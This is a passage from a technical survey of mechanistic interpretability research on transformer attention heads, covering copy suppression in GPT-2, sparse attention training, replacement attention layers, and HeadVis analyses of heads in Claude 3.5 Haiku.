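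The simplest kind of rule generalises the skip-trigram from single tokens to features. For example, one first-layer feature activates when "then" follows an earlier "If". To find such rules, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 key features that most promote the output feature through the OV circuit, then, for each key feature, the 100 query features that attend to it most strongly. They rank these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by gradients. About 100 rules described a majority of the features well, although the fit was worse in later layers.

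Absence rules describe the softmax competition that QK attribution leaves to manual inspection. Another feature in the first layer becomes active at "com" after "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Most of the features with a skip-gram rule had such a distractor. When the researchers put a distractor at the start of a text, the output feature became less active, and adding more copies reduced its activity further. Someone reading only the texts that activate a feature would probably miss such a rule, because those texts lack the distractor. Friedman and colleagues also found a few features that depend on counts, including one whose activity increases with the number of times "games" has occurred.

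The test of the skip-gram rules was fairly easy because it compared the texts on which a feature was most active with texts on which it was inactive. The search also assumes that the head moves the content of the same features that attract its attention. This may not be true, since W_QK and W_OV can read different directions, and Friedman and colleagues list this assumption among the method's limitations.

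*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes a head's score for every pair of features from the weights alone, without any text. It then applies a softmax to each row of scores, as if every feature were a token in the same text. This picks out "key hubs", features that would receive a lot of attention from the queries that attend to them most. The result is only a rough guide to real attention, because most of the features would never occur in the same text.

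### Training the model to attend less

All of these methods have to handle many heads and positions. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduce that number by changing the model. They multiply the attention weight between each pair of positions by a random gate, G_ij, which is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise. They then train the model further to minimise the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at a set target.

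The loss hardly changed, with targets of 3.50 for GPT-2 (3.48 before) and 2.29 for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo (2.25 before). Only 0.22 percent of connections remained active in GPT-2 and 0.44 percent in OLMo. On GPT-2's 64-token texts, an average head has fewer than ten active connections. The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights don't have to add up to 1, and a head can close all its gates instead of attending to a sink.

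Circuits became much smaller. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, nine heads accounted for 90 percent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. In attribution graphs, explaining 90 percent of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80 percent of the effect of "large" on the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues consider their analysis of these heads consistent with a case from Kamath and colleagues, in which Haiku gives the opposite of "petit" in French, but the match is only partial. In Haiku, "opposite" features acted through the queries, and suppressing them there made the model predict "petit" or its synonyms. In the sparse GPT-2, "opposite" features acted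 mainly through the keys, and the queries depended on features for bracketed tokens.

The larger difficulty is that the sparse model predicts text about as well as the original but may do so in a different way. The nine heads show how GPT-2 can copy letters after this training, but the 61 heads of the original may work differently.

### Replacing the attention layers

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, introduces Lorsa, a more readable substitute for an attention layer. The team trains one for each attention layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Lorsa has many more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active at a time. Each head reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to one direction, so its OV circuit has rank 1 and researchers can treat the head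 as a feature.

The researchers could not simplify the QK side in the same way, because performance dropped when they made the queries and keys narrower than in the original model. Instead, they kept the full width and let groups of heads share it. They suggest that where a head attends depends on several dimensions at once. This is consistent with Kamath and colleagues' independent comparisons and with the two to ten dimensions that Lee and colleagues found for order and names.

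OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026, according to the notes for its software package *Llamascopium*, in what it calls complete replacement models. An attribution graph can then include attention features as separate nodes. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the website Neuronpedia can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. For each attention node, the site lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its score, and each feature's marginal contribution.

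These lists explain the scores of the replacement heads, which may attend differently from the original heads. Kamath and colleagues avoided replacing attention layers because errors build up across layers, so the size of the error nodes is the first thing to check in such a graph.

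## What one head does across ordinary text

Wang and colleagues named the heads of the indirect object circuit after what they do in one kind of sentence. GPT-2 small uses the same heads on every other kind of text, and the name "negative name mover" gives little idea of what head 10.7 does in a news article. To find out, researchers have to study the head on a broad sample of text.

### Copy suppression

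In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head has one main role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit.

In "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends from "and" to "love" and makes "love" less likely, which helps the model predict "war". The more the head attends to "love", the more it lowers that word's logit. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head makes a third "Adobe" less likely, so the model can predict "passwords".

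Copy suppression also explains why earlier studies described head 10.7 in different ways. On the indirect object task, it looks like a head that lowers the correct name's logit. On repeated random tokens, it looks like an "anti-induction" head, which attends where an induction head would but lowers the logit that an induction head would raise. It scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small on both measures. Neither behavior requires a special mechanism, because in both tasks the model is about to repeat a token.

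### Testing the two sides of the head

McDougall and colleagues tested the OV circuit with a table like those for one-layer models:

W_U W_OV MLP₁(W_E)

The only change is that the first MLP layer's output for a token replaces its raw embedding, because later layers of GPT-2 small rely more on that output. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token made its own logit one of the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "their". In real text, when the attention weight on a token exceeded 0.1, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2 percent of cases.

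For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a model about to predict that token, and the first MLP layer's outputs for all tokens as the keys. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, the predicted token's own key had the highest score. The match was much weaker when they used ordinary token representations as both queries and keys. This is evidence against the explanation that the head merely matches similar vectors, which it might have done because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

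They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. For each position, they kept only the messages from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted there, and replaced the other messages with averages. From each message they kept, they retained only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. If D_reduced is the average change in the model's predictions after this reduction, and D_removed the change after mean-ablating the head's direct effect, then

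share explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_removed

Both changes are KL divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Restricting both which tokens the head read from and what it wrote preserved 76.9 percent of its effect. Restricting only the reading preserved 95.2 percent, and restricting only the writing preserved 81.1 percent, so most of the loss came from the writing, or OV, side. Part of that loss is probably due to related words. For example, after attending to "prisons", the head may lower the prediction for "prison" even more than the one for "prisons".

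The 76.9 percent figure depends on the measure, and the share was only 45 percent for the absolute change in prediction error on each token. The same restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although none scored as high as head 10.7. A score of 50 percent would therefore have been weak evidence of copy suppression.

### An incomplete account of the query

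The test of the QK circuit on single tokens suggests that the head reads the model's current prediction from the residual stream, along the predicted token's unembedding vector. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention from that direction alone, only 25 percent of the head's effect remained. This rose to 61 percent after two adjustments, one of which added the directions of related words.

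This is consistent with the 95.2 percent result. That experiment chose tokens by how strongly the model predicted them but kept the attention weights produced by the full query. It shows that the head attends to predicted tokens, and the 25 percent result shows that the unembedding direction only partly explains why. The query also contains something else that matters, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents. In an accompanying post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they write that they had long believed the simpler explanation because all their earlier experiments agreed with it.

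They also can't explain why the model has such a head. It may correct overconfidence, since without the head's direct effect, GPT-2 small went from overconfident on balance to underconfident. But the head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better, and its benefit comes largely from a minority of cases where it helps a lot.

McDougall and colleagues also attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in the indirect object circuit to the negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

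A similar correction applies to heads that seem to promote facts. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) found that these heads suppress copying in general, not just copying of falsehoods. They make the true answer more likely when a prompt contains a false claim, but strengthening them can also make correct facts less likely. Someone who tested them only on prompts with false claims could easily conclude that they promote truth specifically.

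### Heads with more than one role

A single role covers an unusually large share of head 10.7's behaviour. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied a head that makes the next item in a sequence, such as a number or a day, a more likely prediction. This was the head's most common function on ordinary text, but it also completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens, and predicted items more than one step ahead in a sequence.

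A head's role on one task can also be hard to determine. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) fits a gate to each head to find out whether the head helps a task, hinders it or makes no difference, and repeats the fit with different random seeds. In models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 84 percent of heads helped or hindered in at least one run. In most of the models, though, fewer than 5 percent of heads helped in every run on the syntax and commonsense tasks. Perhaps many different sets of heads can do the same task, in which case a head's apparent role depends on which others are available.

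Attention to the relevant words does not prove that a head has any role. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads that attended to several kinds of word pairs across languages and tasks. One head in the translation model EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the expected words in tests of formality and inflection, but changing that attention did not significantly affect accuracy. This result is inconclusive because the method can detect a benefit only on tasks that are difficult for the model.

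### HeadVis and a head that matches rhymes

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for examining heads on a broad range of text. It shows the passages on which a head attends most strongly and the tokens it most often attends from and to. For any pair of positions, it also shows the features that contribute to the attention score (QK attribution) and to what the head writes. Anthropic released part of the tool publicly in May 2026. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

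Luger and colleagues describe four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first is an induction head that doesn't need an exact match. In a poem, it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't occurred before. The features explain why:

| | Literal induction | The rhyme head |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Current token is X | "Ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key | Token after X | Line break after an "ee" sound |
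| What the head copies | The attended token | The attended line break |

The head is looser than a literal induction head only in its QK circuit. Its OV circuit works the same way, turning "the current token is a line break" into "predict a line break". From the attention pattern alone, one might think the head specialized in punctuation.

Other heads matched words with their translations, antonyms or related family terms, such as "aunt" with "uncle". The usual induction score can miss these heads because it counts only exact repetitions. In Haiku, heads that match exactly tended to be in early layers, and those that match more loosely in middle layers.

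### Three behaviours in the line-width head

The second head came from earlier research on how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*). It attends from one line break to the previous one and, with the help of heads that count characters, computes the line width. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text the head also does two things unrelated to line breaking. It connects the parts of a long word, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also connects the parts of a year, which Haiku's tokenizer splits after the first digit, so in "1776" it attends from "776" to "1".

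These could still have been one behaviour if the head's queries and keys were similar in all three cases. Luger and colleagues checked with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, in the keys and in the head's output. The researchers caution that the directions with the most variation aren't necessarily the ones that affect attention. Still, the clusters and the clear patterns in the text together make them fairly confident that the head has several behaviours. They suggest a stricter test, which they haven't carried out, of replacing the head with three heads that each have one behaviour and checking whether together they reproduce its output.

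The QK attributions for years paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head would treat every year from 1000 to 1999 alike. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cutoff, and there was no sign of it in the attention patterns or the attributions.

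An attention head can combine unrelated behaviours in a way that later layers can distinguish. A single MLP neuron writes along one direction, so distinguishing its meanings requires the outputs of other neurons. A head can write in many directions, with one set for years and another for line widths, so later components can distinguish the two using that head's output alone. It is unknown whether the line-width head works this way.

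Conversely, several heads may share one behaviour. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reports that about 25 percent of the units in its substitute attention layers correspond to computations spread across several original heads. Luger and colleagues still know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Their standard is higher because they want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together.

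### One general behaviour or many specific ones?

The third head is one that Kamath and colleagues had found attending to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. They had warned that their labels described a head's role on one prompt, which they didn't expect to be its only role. Another post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls any head an "answer selection head" if attending to the correct option is at least one of its mechanisms.

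None of the passages where the head attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues examined examples such as classifying the sentiment of a text and following a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key contained a feature for content the model had marked as relevant, and the query contained a feature for being about to produce such content. The OV circuit then copied information from the attended position. "Answer selection" may therefore be one case of a more general behaviour, in which the head finds the part of the context the model is about to repeat.

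But the examples used different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurred with the key feature for sentiment, so the head might have many separate behaviours that merely look alike. Principal component analysis didn't resolve this, because the queries, keys and outputs all formed one continuous cloud.

Luger and colleagues next passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix, W_K, and searched for other features that W_K maps to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in contexts other than multiple choice. These features were nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so their similarity came from W_K. They found the same pattern on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a feature for years were all about years.

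The head treats different features as nearly equivalent, which is good evidence that it has a single behaviour. Luger and colleagues lean towards that conclusion but aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the behaviour precise enough to test on new text. A phrase like "relevant content" could fit almost any example after the fact.

### Attention to the odd one out

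The last head attends mostly between the names of places, people and teams. It does not consistently connect things that belong together, as two examples show. The head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team for which he is better known. In a sentence that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did.

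They generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one city was in a different country. In 98 percent of them, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. They call this same-set suppression.

To see how the head does it, they computed a query for each country and a key for each city, using short neutral phrases, and subtracted the averages. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the cities' keys averaged −0.47 for its own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so W_Q and W_K reverse the sign.

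The near-zero value for foreign cities suggests that the head singles them out by lowering the scores of the cities that belong, rather than by raising theirs. If four cities score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, a softmax over just these five gives the foreign city 65 percent of the attention and each of the others 9 percent, even though the foreign city's score is only average.

The results on ordinary text were much less clear. Some of the passages had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned places from only one region, so there was no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

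### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

One passage seemed to make no sense at all. From "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", the head gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, however, and the QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. Luger and colleagues replaced the country in the text and measured the attention to "a" again:

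| Place named in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The word "a" has no connection with Zambia, so Luger and colleagues investigated how a Zambian feature had got there. They looked for an earlier head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity and the only earlier word related to the country. They found one, and its OV circuit writes the Zambian features that the later head's keys read. In this example of K-composition, the later head attends to "a" because of what the earlier head wrote at that position, and it might have attended to any other word in the same place.

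The replacements are convincing evidence that the country in the query matters. They fit same-set suppression, since attention was lowest for Zambia and its capital, but they don't explain why Ivory Coast drew three times as much attention as the typical African country. The evidence for the earlier head's role comes from its attention and weights. Removing the Zambian features at "a", or blocking the earlier head's attention to "chikumbuso", would test that role directly.

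Luger and colleagues explain where this head attends but don't establish how its output affects the model's predictions. Because they studied one pair of positions at a time, they could have missed rules that depend on competition between tokens, such as attending to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind if it isn't. They don't know how often heads behave this way.
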